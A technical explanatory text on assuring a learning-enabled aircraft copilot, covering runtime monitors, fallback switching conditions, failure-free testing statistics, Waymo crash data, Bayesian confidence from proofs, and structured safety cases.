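A false assumption doesn't necessarily put the vehicle in danger. Ruchkin and colleagues explain that A5 is irrelevant while the vehicle is detecting an obstacle, and that A3 and A6 are irrelevant while it isn't. An alarm for every false assumption would therefore be too cautious. But their printed formula reverses A5 and A6, requiring A6 when the vehicle detects nothing and A5 when it detects something. A monitor built from this formula could report no problem while the vehicle heads for an obstacle it has missed. Swapping the two assumptions fixes the formula.

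Because the true distances are unknown, each assumption gets a probability instead of a definite verdict. If four relevant assumptions each hold with 95% probability and are independent, the probability that all four hold is 81%. But murky water can spoil several sonar estimates at once, so the assumptions may well not be independent. Without knowing how they depend on each other, one can say only that the probability that all four hold is between 80% and 95%. Ruchkin and colleagues propose modelling these dependencies, but they do not test the method in their position paper.

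### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The usual assumption for a neural network is that its inputs resemble those it was trained and tested on. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use a network that finds the runway in a camera image to distinguish whether this assumption holds from two related questions.

One monitor checks the operating conditions, for example that the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within 4 degrees of its direction. These are ordinary rules, which engineers can verify. A second monitor compares the image's brightness, saturation, pixel variety and number of edges with those of the training images, and rejects extreme values. A third looks for signs of an error inside the network by checking whether its internal values fall within the ranges they had during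 correct detections.

These monitors catch different problems. Dario and colleagues added fog, blur and noise to test images without changing the recorded position of the aircraft, so the monitor for operating conditions could not detect the damage. Conversely, about 36% of the 12,212 synthetic training images lay outside the stated operating conditions, and the team removed them before training. Otherwise the network's developers would have counted some forbidden situations as familiar.

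An unfamiliar input is not always dangerous. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart. Changing the pole's mass made the inputs unfamiliar, but on average the network still kept the pole upright. They therefore prefer to predict danger directly. Their monitor forecasts a vehicle's path five steps ahead and raises an alarm if the path, with a margin for error, comes too close to an obstacle. The margin grows when recent forecasts have been wrong.

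This method makes no assumption about how familiar the inputs are, but its guarantee is an average over time. With Lin and colleagues' settings, the target is for the margin to be too small at 10% of steps. For a run of 200 steps, their bound is 20.5%, or 41 steps, and these could include the last few before a collision. They tested the monitor on simulated cars and assumed that it had the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, which a copilot with a doubtful GPS would not have.

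### Conformal anomaly detection

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and conformal anomaly detection sets one with a known false-alarm rate. Laxhammar introduced the method in 2014, according to *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025). The method requires a score for how unusual an input is and a calibration set of normal examples that were not used to train the score.

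Suppose the calibration set has 99 images. The monitor scores how strange a new image is, then computes the p-value, which is the fraction of calibration images that are at least as strange. It raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.05, which means at most four calibration images are at least as strange as the new one. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking by strangeness. It therefore has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and causing a false alarm.

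*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that this guarantee is largely independent of the scoring model. The guarantee therefore does not determine how many unfamiliar images the monitor will catch. Random scores would give the same 5% false-alarm rate but catch only 5% of unfamiliar images. The guarantee also applies to each image separately, so at 20 images a second, a 5% rate means one false alarm every second on average.

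Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, reduce these alarms by combining evidence. Their score comes from a second network that compresses and rebuilds images, and rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. The network produces ten rebuilt versions of each image, each with a p-value. The monitor computes a product that grows only if many p-values are small. In a simplified version, each p-value contributes a factor of 0.5/√p. Ten p-values of 0.01 give 5¹⁰ (almost ten million), while ten of 0.5 give about 0.03. The monitor adds up the logarithms of these products over successive images, subtracts a constant each time, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

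In a driving-simulator test of the monitor, a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h had to brake behind a stopped vehicle about 100 metres ahead. The car used a network to estimate the distance from camera images. Its training included only light rain, but in 92 of the 200 runs the rain became heavier.

| Result with ten rebuilt versions per image | Value |
|---|---|
| Runs with familiar rain that caused a false alarm | 0 of 108 |
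| Runs with heavier rain that the monitor missed | 0 of 92 |
| Average delay after the rain became unfamiliar | 18.65 images, or 0.93 seconds |

Other settings caused up to two false alarms. These results are good, but the test was easy because heavy rain changes the whole image. If the car hasn't started braking, it travels 23 to 26 metres during the average delay, about a quarter of the available distance. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 images. If they used the same 200 runs for this search, the results would likely be worse on new runs. The 5% calculation doesn't apply to the final alarm, because that alarm depends on the tuned threshold.

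In a second experiment, lines painted on the road misled a self-driving network. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36, the monitor correctly flagged unusual images, but the alarms weren't needed to prevent a crash. A harder test used airport photographs, with aircraft and ground vehicles as the familiar classes and people as the unfamiliar one. In the slides *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos reports an area under the ROC curve of about 0.85, which means the monitor scored a random picture of a person as more unusual than a random picture from a familiar class about 85% of the time. That isn't good enough for a landing pad, where the monitor must detect people.

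A limit on missed dangers matters more for safety than a limit on false alarms, but it requires examples of danger. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, obtained 50 such examples by simulating test flights with varying aircraft characteristics until the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. They calibrated a monitor to alert the pilot 0.25 seconds before that point, with a chosen limit on the share of dangerous flights it misses.

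With 50 examples, this limit cannot be lower than 1/51, or about 2%, because a new dangerous flight has a 1 in 51 chance of looking less dangerous than all of them. A limit of 0.1% would require 999 examples. In further simulated flights, the monitor's miss rate stayed within the limit. The guarantee holds for a real aircraft only if the aircraft's characteristics follow the same probability distribution as in the simulations. A pilot who takes longer than a quarter of a second to react would need an earlier alert.

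### Switching while the fallback can still recover

An alarm is most useful if a program can act on it. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001, a simple verified controller backs up a complex one. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the system nears the limit of safe operation. According to *GURU*, engineers have since used this pattern in flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback need not be as capable as the complex controller. A fallback for the copilot might only warn the pilot and hold a safe course.

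Verifying the fallback is not enough, because even a perfect brake is useless one metre from a wall. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the aircraft safe. The monitor checks the state every Δ seconds, and a switch takes effect d seconds after the check that triggers it. The monitor may let the agent continue only if

Reach(x, Δ + d) ⊆ R

where x is the current state and Reach(x, t) contains every state the aircraft could enter within t seconds, whatever the agent commands.

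This works because, when a check fails, the previous check has passed, so the aircraft stays in R for Δ + d seconds after that earlier check. The switch takes effect just as this period ends, so the fallback takes over in a state from which it can recover. The agent may take control only if the initial check passes. Reach must also include every state the aircraft could reach, so a monitor that computes it during the flight can overestimate the set but must not underestimate it. The computing time counts towards d.

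The engine-failure copilot received new data every 200 milliseconds and took up to 100 milliseconds to execute a rule. In the worst case, an event happens just after a refresh and the aircraft doesn't respond for 0.3 seconds. At 80 knots, or 41.2 metres per second, the aircraft covers about 12 metres in that time. If the response requires three rules in succession, the delay rises to 0.5 seconds and the distance to 21 metres.

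For an aircraft that must stop before the end of a runway, the condition becomes a formula. Let s be the remaining distance, v the speed, t the total delay, a the acceleration during the delay and b the braking:

s ≥ vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b)

Assume that the brakes slow the aircraft by 3 metres per second every second. From 80 knots, it needs 282 metres to stop once the brakes come on. Adding the 12 metres it travels before then gives about 295 metres. If the engines are still accelerating it by 2 metres per second every second until the brakes come on, it will be moving slightly faster by then, and the total rises to 303 metres. In that case, if the monitor switched with only 282 metres of runway left, the aircraft would run 21 metres past the end. If the measured position could also be wrong by 10 metres, the monitor would have to switch 10 metres earlier.

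### When there is no safe fallback

Pilots already use a switching condition of this kind during take-off. The speed V1 is the boundary of R for the fallback "brake", and above V1 the fallback is to continue the take-off. A monitor for the copilot would likewise need a fallback for each phase of the flight.

An aircraft can rarely stop in the air, and waiting can use up its alternatives. The copilot's diversion to pad C left one minute of battery beyond the reserve. If pad C were the last clear pad, the aircraft could pursue other plans for that minute before it had to divert, provided it got no further from the pad. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that related methods for road vehicles check that a fallback is feasible before the vehicle starts a manoeuvre. The framework itself checks whether a high-level command leaves enough of the remaining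 budget to complete the mission. The copilot needs a similar check before it accepts a new route, because R may be empty by the time the aircraft is halfway there.

If a phase of flight has no safe fallback, the monitor can report a failure but cannot prevent its consequences. Engineers then have to verify the agent as if it had no monitor, or keep it out of that phase. Handing control to the pilot is a fallback only if the pilot can take over and recover in the time available, so d must include the pilot's reaction time.

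### Monitors that share a faulty sensor

The switching condition refers to the true state x, but the monitor has only measurements. If the agent and the monitor rely on the same faulty GPS, both may calculate that the aircraft is well clear of a building when it is not. More generally, Bollig explains that no monitor can distinguish a run with a fault from a run without it if both produce the same observations. In another of his examples, the fault always becomes visible eventually, but the delay has no upper bound. Such a fault is detectable in theory, but the switching condition cannot rely on its detection because it needs a finite d.

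Comparing several measurements from one sensor catches only some faults. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a consistency check from satellite navigation to the runway points that a network finds in an image. The check measures how badly the points fit together. The researchers tested it by misplacing points at the far end of the runway by 184 metres. But if an error moved all the points to where they would appear from a different aircraft position, they would still fit together and the check would pass.

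The monitor therefore needs at least one source of information that the agent's fault cannot affect, such as a radar altimeter or a position from the ground. Software faults can also be shared. *GURU* reports that in nuclear control systems the main concern about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. A second copy of the same monitor protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the monitor's rules.

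### When the fallback becomes the normal mode

A monitor could prevent every accident by always choosing the fallback, so its evaluation has to account for unnecessary interventions. Dario and colleagues use three measures: safety gain for dangerous images that the monitor rejects, residual hazard for dangerous images that it accepts, and availability cost for safe images that it rejects. Suppose a network is wrong on 2% of images, and the monitor rejects 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. The safety gain is 1.8% of all images, the residual hazard is 0.2%, and the availability cost is 9.8%. About 84% of the monitor's interventions are unnecessary.

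The check that Pasareanu describes for the taxiing aircraft rejects 17.9% of images, and the system hands control to the pilot after a set number of rejections. If the system required three rejections in a row and rejections were independent, a taxi run with 1,000 images would end in a handover about 99% of the time. Requiring six in a row would reduce this to about 3%. But each extra image adds to the delay d, so the monitor would have to keep a larger distance from the edge of the taxiway. Six in a row would also be much more common if rejections come in groups, as a network's errors can.

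Frequent alarms affect how people respond to them, but they also cause engineering problems even when no human is involved. A fallback designed for a few seconds of emergency use may drain the battery or block a runway if it runs for half of every flight. The fallback also has to return control eventually, and it should do so only after the agent passes the initial check again. If the return doesn't require an additional margin, a small measurement error near the boundary could make the system switch back and forth several times a second.

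Before deployment, engineers should therefore measure how much of the time the fallback is in control under ordinary conditions. If it is in control most of the time, they can improve the sensors, train the network on the conditions that cause the alarms, or restrict flights to conditions in which alarms are rare. Raising the alarm threshold is the easiest option, but it is acceptable only if the system still switches to the fallback early enough for the fallback to recover.

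## How much confidence testing and operating experience can give

Test flights provide evidence that no proof can, because they use the real program, sensors and pilots instead of models of them. But a record without failures supports only a limited claim, and the limit is easy to calculate.

### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. A trial might be a whole flight or a single demand, meaning one occasion on which the agent has to act. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, an engineer needs so many clean trials that an agent with failure probability p would get through them all with probability at most 1 − C:

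(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, and therefore n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, a claim at 95% confidence needs about 3/p trials. For a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, the exact numbers are 693 trials at 50% confidence, 2,995 at 95% and 4,603 at 99%.

A confidence of 95% means that an agent that isn't good enough would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the agent is good enough with probability 95%. Good agents can also fail the test. An agent whose true failure probability is a tenth of the claimed limit still fails at least once in 26% of these tests. To pass 95% of the time, its failure probability has to be about 58 times lower than the limit. An engineer can plan a longer test, of about 4.7/p trials, that allows one failure.

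### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive. By the formula, demonstrating it takes 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours. One aircraft flying continuously would need about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years and would collect only 3% of the evidence in its 30 years of service.

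Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, which would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from the progress of debugging. For six experimental programs, they fitted a trend to the failure rate after each repair and calculated that finding the last fault that mattered would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and each later repair reduces the failure rate by less. In a command and control system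 they analysed, twelve times as much testing raised the mean time to failure less than fourfold.

Faster testing helps if the system makes decisions infrequently. In Butler and Finelli's example, each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a day would need only 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli saw little use for this in flight control, where inputs arrive at least ten times a second. A copilot that makes only high-level choices is more promising, because it may have to decide about a failed GPS only once in hundreds of flights, and a computer can present thousands of such cases overnight. However, each test has to reproduce the situation that led to the decision, and a person or program has to judge whether the answer was right.

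### What driverless fleets have logged

Road vehicles have an easier target, since people compare them with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, start from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

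A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected to the assumption of a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The calculation is correct, but a fleet that large would already be in public use, so the public would be taking part in the test.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently analysed about 50 million earlier Waymo miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) report its results.

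| Kind of crash | Analysis | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious enough to report to the police | IIHS | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The first row is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, so any doubt has to concern the comparison itself. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. Its human benchmark excludes freeways and assumes that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car, so the figures may mainly show the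 benefit of automatic emergency braking. The IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company shared its mileage. In Austin, the IIHS found 4% more crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't support their claim about deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The miles also include a death. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. An engineer might not call this a failure of the Waymo, but the company's own comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. If this were the only death, a test designed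 to allow one would need about 435 million miles. The fleet added 50 million in the second quarter of 2026, so if there are no more deaths, it could reach 435 million in about ten months at that rate.

At an average of 25 miles per hour, driving 271 million miles takes about 11 million hours. This is the strongest record in the field the table covers, but it is less than 1/250 of the hours needed for the airliner requirement.

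### When the agent changes between trials

The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use, that they are independent, and that the agent stays the same throughout. All three assumptions are harder to defend if the agent learns.

Suppose the copilot has trouble only when the GPS signal fades and returns, which happens on 1% of test flights but 10% of real ones. Three thousand clean test flights include only about 30 such cases, so the failure probability in that situation could still be as high as 10%. In real use, the copilot could then fail on 1% of flights, ten times the rate the test seemed to rule out. Waymo's cars met an unfamiliar situation like this in 2026. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that the recall followed several incidents in which cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Millions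 of miles on city streets provide little evidence about how the cars handle closed ramps. A copilot that learns can itself create a mismatch between testing and real use, because if it learns to warn less often, its pilots become less used to responding.

Trials are not independent if many of them share a cause of failure. If the agent always fails with a certain kind of pilot, 3,000 flights with 30 pilots are a sample of only 30, and up to about 10% of pilots could be of that kind. Learning also makes trials dependent, even when the pilots differ, because a bad rule learned on flight 40 affects every later flight.

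A change to the agent can make earlier trials irrelevant. If the copilot learns a new rule every 100 flights, no version flies more than 100 times, and even 100 flights without a failure support only the claim that the failure probability is below 3%. Butler and Finelli point out that a failure probability that varies over time requires even more testing, because engineers have to estimate it separately for each point in time. Repairs are changes too, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence that a repair has not introduced a new fault is to run the repaired program for a long time.

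Waymo changed its software to try to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the American road safety regulator found that most of the reported incidents happened after the company said the corrected software was fully deployed. The company could not rely on its earlier mileage to show that the correction worked. The later incidents do not prove that the correction made things worse, since the fleet was growing and schools were watching for violations.

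In one of these cases, a person made the error. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. The system under test therefore includes the people who advise the car, and new staff or instructions change that system as much as new software does.

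For an agent that learns, an engineer can make trials independent again by treating a period of learning as one trial. In each trial, a fresh copy of the agent learns over 500 flights, and the trial counts as a failure if anything goes wrong on any of them. After 2,995 trials without a failure, the engineer can claim at 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 copies fail within their first 500 flights, whatever they learn. This takes about 1.5 million flights, which in practice only a simulator can provide.

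### Adding a proof to the test results

An engineer who relies only on testing starts by assuming that any failure rate is possible. A proof gives the engineer a reason to believe the failure rate may be exactly zero, at least for the requirement that was proved. The engineer can then use Bayes' rule to combine this belief with the test results.

Suppose that, after a proof, an engineer gives a probability of 0.9 that the agent has no relevant fault. If it has one, assume that it fails once in 1,000 demands on average. A faulty agent would survive 1,000 demands with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.368. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the probability of a fault is therefore

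(0.1 × 0.368) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.039

The expected failure rate is 0.039 × 0.001, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. An engineer who began by considering every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely would estimate about 10⁻³ from the same test, so the proof lowers the estimate 25-fold. A single failure would cancel this advantage, because it would show that the agent has a fault.

The effect is much greater over a long period. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, writes the probability of surviving n demands as

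π + (1 − π)(1 − q)ⁿ

where π is the probability of no fault and q the failure probability of a faulty system. (The symbols are simplified here.) The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays at π. With π = 0.9, the agent has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it flies. Testing alone gives nothing comparable. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumption of complete ignorance, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for t more. After 100,000 hours, which Rushby considers the practical limit of testing, the chance of reaching another billion is 1 in 10,000.

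### What could justify a probability of 0.9

A record of success with similar agents is hard to use as evidence for a new one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 0.9. But an agent would count as a success only if it were known to have no relevant fault, and testing cannot establish that. The eight agents would also have to resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure the similarity of software.

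The engineer can instead estimate how likely each condition of the proof is to be false. Suppose there are five: the translation covers every run of the agent, the environment model covers every input, the pilot behaves as assumed, the property captures the danger, and the checker and the on-board program contain no further errors. If each has at most a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%, even if the conditions depend on each other. A confidence of 0.9 is therefore demanding. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found errors in both their translation and their requirements, so 98% confidence in a first attempt at either is hardly justified. Independent translations that agree, properties that fail when they should, and simulator studies with pilots can each justify higher confidence.

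Littlewood and Strigini add that an error in a proof leaves the failure rate completely open, from very low to very high. In 1993, they thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* is more sceptical of such numbers in general. It quotes a guidance document that found no method of predicting reliability from development data that deserved confidence. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not practical in all. A figure of 0.9 is therefore a judgement, useful mainly because others can see which doubts it includes and argue about them.

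A neural network provides even less basis for such a judgement, because it has no explicit requirements. Rushby therefore suggests estimating π for a simple monitor that checks the network's behaviour against safety rules. The probability that both fail on a demand is then at most the network's failure probability times the probability that the monitor is faulty. If tests show that the network fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and the monitor is fault-free with probability 0.99, the probability that both fail is below 1 in a million. Besides the usual conditions for a monitor, this calculation requires that the two estimates share no hidden cause of error, such as a misunderstood safety rule.

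### The worst case over what is unknown

The example used an assumed failure rate of one in 1,000 demands for a faulty agent, but nobody knows the actual rate. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs the engineer can defend (here, the 0.9) and assumes the worst case for everything else.

If a faulty agent fails often, 1,000 clean demands make a fault very unlikely. If it fails extremely rarely, the fault may still be there but does little harm. The worst case lies in between, where q is slightly above 1/n. For n = 1,000 and π = 0.9, the expected failure rate peaks at 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, so the assumption of 1 in 1,000 was already almost the worst possible. Spreading the belief over several values of q cannot make the result worse than the worst single value. When π is 0.9 or more, the bound is roughly

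(1 − π) / (2.7 × π × n)

| Probability of no fault | Highest expected failure rate after 1,000 clean demands | Clean demands needed for 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 280 million |
| 0.9 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 39 million |
| 0.99 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 million |
| 0.999 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 370,000 |

Reducing the doubt about the proof tenfold therefore has about the same benefit as doing ten times more testing. For most projects, another check of the translation will take much less effort than testing another 35 million demands.

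Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, regard uncertainty about safety claims as inevitable and expect these claims to keep involving expert judgement. Their conservative approach does not require the expert to specify a complete prior, but the worst case it assumes may be far from the truth. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* acknowledges that some of its results are very conservative and proposes ways to deal with this. It also suggests that regulators can treat such results as a warning about claims based on less rigorous reasoning.

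Rushby describes how a manufacturer could build up confidence in stages. A new aircraft type starts with few aircraft, so the flight tests only have to support the first six months of service. If those months pass without a failure, they support the next six, when more aircraft are flying. With π = 0.9, the worst-case probability of another failure-free period as long as all experience so far is about 97%. If total hours of experience doubled every six months, they would grow from 100,000 to a billion in seven years. Passengers would bear the remaining risk, and the manufacturer would have to ground the fleet after a failure. If a copilot learned during those years, each new rule would interrupt the build-up unless a proof covered what the copilot learns.

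### Simulated flights

Computers can simulate flight hours much faster than aircraft can fly them. Ten thousand computers, each running at 34 times real speed, would simulate three billion hours in a year. Simulation is especially useful for agents that change, because a manufacturer can repeat it whenever the agent learns a rule.

Rare-event sampling reduces the number of simulated flights needed by making dangerous conditions more common and then correcting the estimate for this. Suppose GPS fails on 1 flight in 1,000, the pilot misses 1 warning in 100, and the agent causes an accident in 1% of cases where both happen. Accidents then occur on 1 flight in 10 million. An engineer simulates 10,000 flights with each condition present half the time. About 2,500 flights have both conditions, and about 25 of these end in an accident. Weighting each accident by (0.001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5), or 0.00004,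 corrects for the inflated frequencies. The estimated accident rate is 25 × 0.00004 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 10 million. Ordinary simulation would need about 250 million flights to produce 25 accidents.

Another technique, called splitting, copies the simulated flights that come closest to danger and continues each copy with different random events. If one flight in ten comes within 2,000 feet of another aircraft, one in ten of those comes within 1,000 feet, and one in ten of those comes within 500 feet, the probability of coming within 500 feet is 1 in 1,000. The engineer can estimate each of these fractions from a modest number of flights. Splitting works when danger builds up gradually, as it does between two approaching aircraft. It doesn't help to find a rule that fails only when the throttle is exactly 0.9, because the rule works correctly at values near 0.9.

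Both techniques produce precise estimates for the simulated world. If storms disturb the GPS signal and distract the pilot, the pilot might miss 1 warning in 10 during a GPS failure instead of 1 in 100, and the true accident rate would be ten times the estimate. A simulator, like an environment model, leaves out any condition that nobody put into it. Rushby doubts that even high-fidelity simulation can reach the reliability that airliners require.

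More simulation stops being useful once most of the estimated failure rate comes from doubt about the simulator. Suppose simulation results support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight, but there is a 1% chance that the simulator misrepresents something important, in which case the rate could be 10⁻⁴. The expected rate is then about 10⁻⁶, almost all of it from that 1% chance. Running a hundred times as many simulated flights would not noticeably change this figure.

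To reduce that doubt, engineers have to compare the simulator with real flights, and the formula for failure-free trials applies again. If the simulator correctly reproduces 300 real flights in a row, they can claim at 95% confidence that it misrepresents fewer than 1% of flights like those. To test the simulator under rare conditions, engineers would have to create those conditions deliberately, for example by switching off GPS in flight with a safety pilot on board.

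## Building the safety case and getting it accepted

By now the manufacturer has proofs, monitor logs, test records and simulation results, each valid under its own assumptions. A safety case connects this evidence to the regulator's decision about whether the copilot may fly. It starts with a claim about the aircraft, breaks this into smaller claims that together imply it, and stops at claims for which somebody can produce evidence.

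### A safety case for one piece of advice

Suppose a copilot agent can recommend a different position sensor, but only the pilot can decide to switch, and the agent's rules stay fixed during the flight. The top claim could be that, on the approved city routes, the agent's advice leaves the aircraft navigating by a dangerously wrong position on fewer than 1 flight in 10,000. "Dangerously wrong" might mean off by more than 50 metres for more than four seconds.

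| Claim | Evidence | Assumption under this step |
|---|---|---|
| C1. The agent recommends only sensors it believes reliable, and warns whenever it believes the active one is not | Model checking of the rule set | The model includes every run of the agent and every input that can occur |
| C2. The agent holds a dangerously false belief about a sensor on fewer than 1 flight in 20,000 | 60,000 recorded flights replayed through the agent, with an independent record of the true position | The recorded flights resemble future ones |
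| C3. The active sensor changes only if the pilot agrees | Proof about a small program that blocks all other changes | No other program can change the sensor |
| C4. The pilot answers too late on fewer than 1 flight in 20,000 | 119 warnings in a simulator, all answered in time | Pilots respond in the air as they do in the simulator, and warnings occur on at most 1 flight in 500 |
| C5. The aircraft carries the rules that were checked | Comparison of files before departure, with all learning switched off | The comparison covers every file that affects behaviour |

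The argument for the top claim covers the four ways the advice could leave the aircraft on a bad position: the agent has a false belief, it gives the wrong advice from true beliefs, the sensor changes without consent, or the pilot answers too late. C1 and C5 exclude wrong advice from true beliefs, and C3 excludes a change without consent. C2 and C4 limit the other two cases to 1 flight in 20,000 each, so the total is at most 1 in 10,000, even if the two kinds of failure tend to occur together. Each limit is supported by a test result with 95% confidence, so the confidence in both together may be as low as 90%.

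Writing the argument down shows that the four cases miss a possible failure. Suppose the agent correctly recommends Lidar, and Lidar fails while the pilot is reading the message. The aircraft then switches to a failed sensor, even though the agent's belief was true when it gave the advice and the pilot agreed in time. The designer can close this gap by having the agent check the sensor again at the moment of the switch, and by adding this requirement to C1.

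As worded, the top claim also leaves out how the pilot responds to the copilot's advice. If the pilot rejects a correct warning and keeps using the bad sensor, the claim still holds because the advice was right. A regulator who cares about the aircraft as a whole may ask for a broader claim.

### The method of Bloomfield and Rushby

Diagrams of claims are easy to draw, and a weak step in a free-form argument can go unnoticed if it is plausibly worded. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby therefore proposed a stricter method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It permits five kinds of step, most of which have a side condition that the argument's author must justify separately.

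- Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one, such as "the advice is safe" with the 50 metres and four seconds above.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another. C1 is about the agent, while the evidence is about its model, so the side condition is that the model includes every run of the agent.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts. Its side condition is that the parts cover everything, which failed in the case of the Lidar that breaks while the pilot is reading.
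- Calculation combines numbers, as in the sum of the two rates.
- Evidence incorporation goes from a measurement to the claim it supports, for example from 119 timely answers to a rate for pilots in general.

Bloomfield and Rushby want the steps above the evidence to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that a claim must be true if its sub-claims and side conditions are true. All the uncertainty is then in the evidence and the side conditions, where a reviewer can find it.

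A defeater is a reason to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater, such as a recorded flight with a wrong recommendation, contradicts a claim. An undercutting defeater undermines the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If someone finds that the translator mishandles ties between operators, C1 may still be true, but the proof no longer shows it. The case is complete when it meets what Bloomfield and Rushby call the indefeasibility criterion, meaning that its authors have searched for defeaters so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision.

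### Three doubts about the copilot

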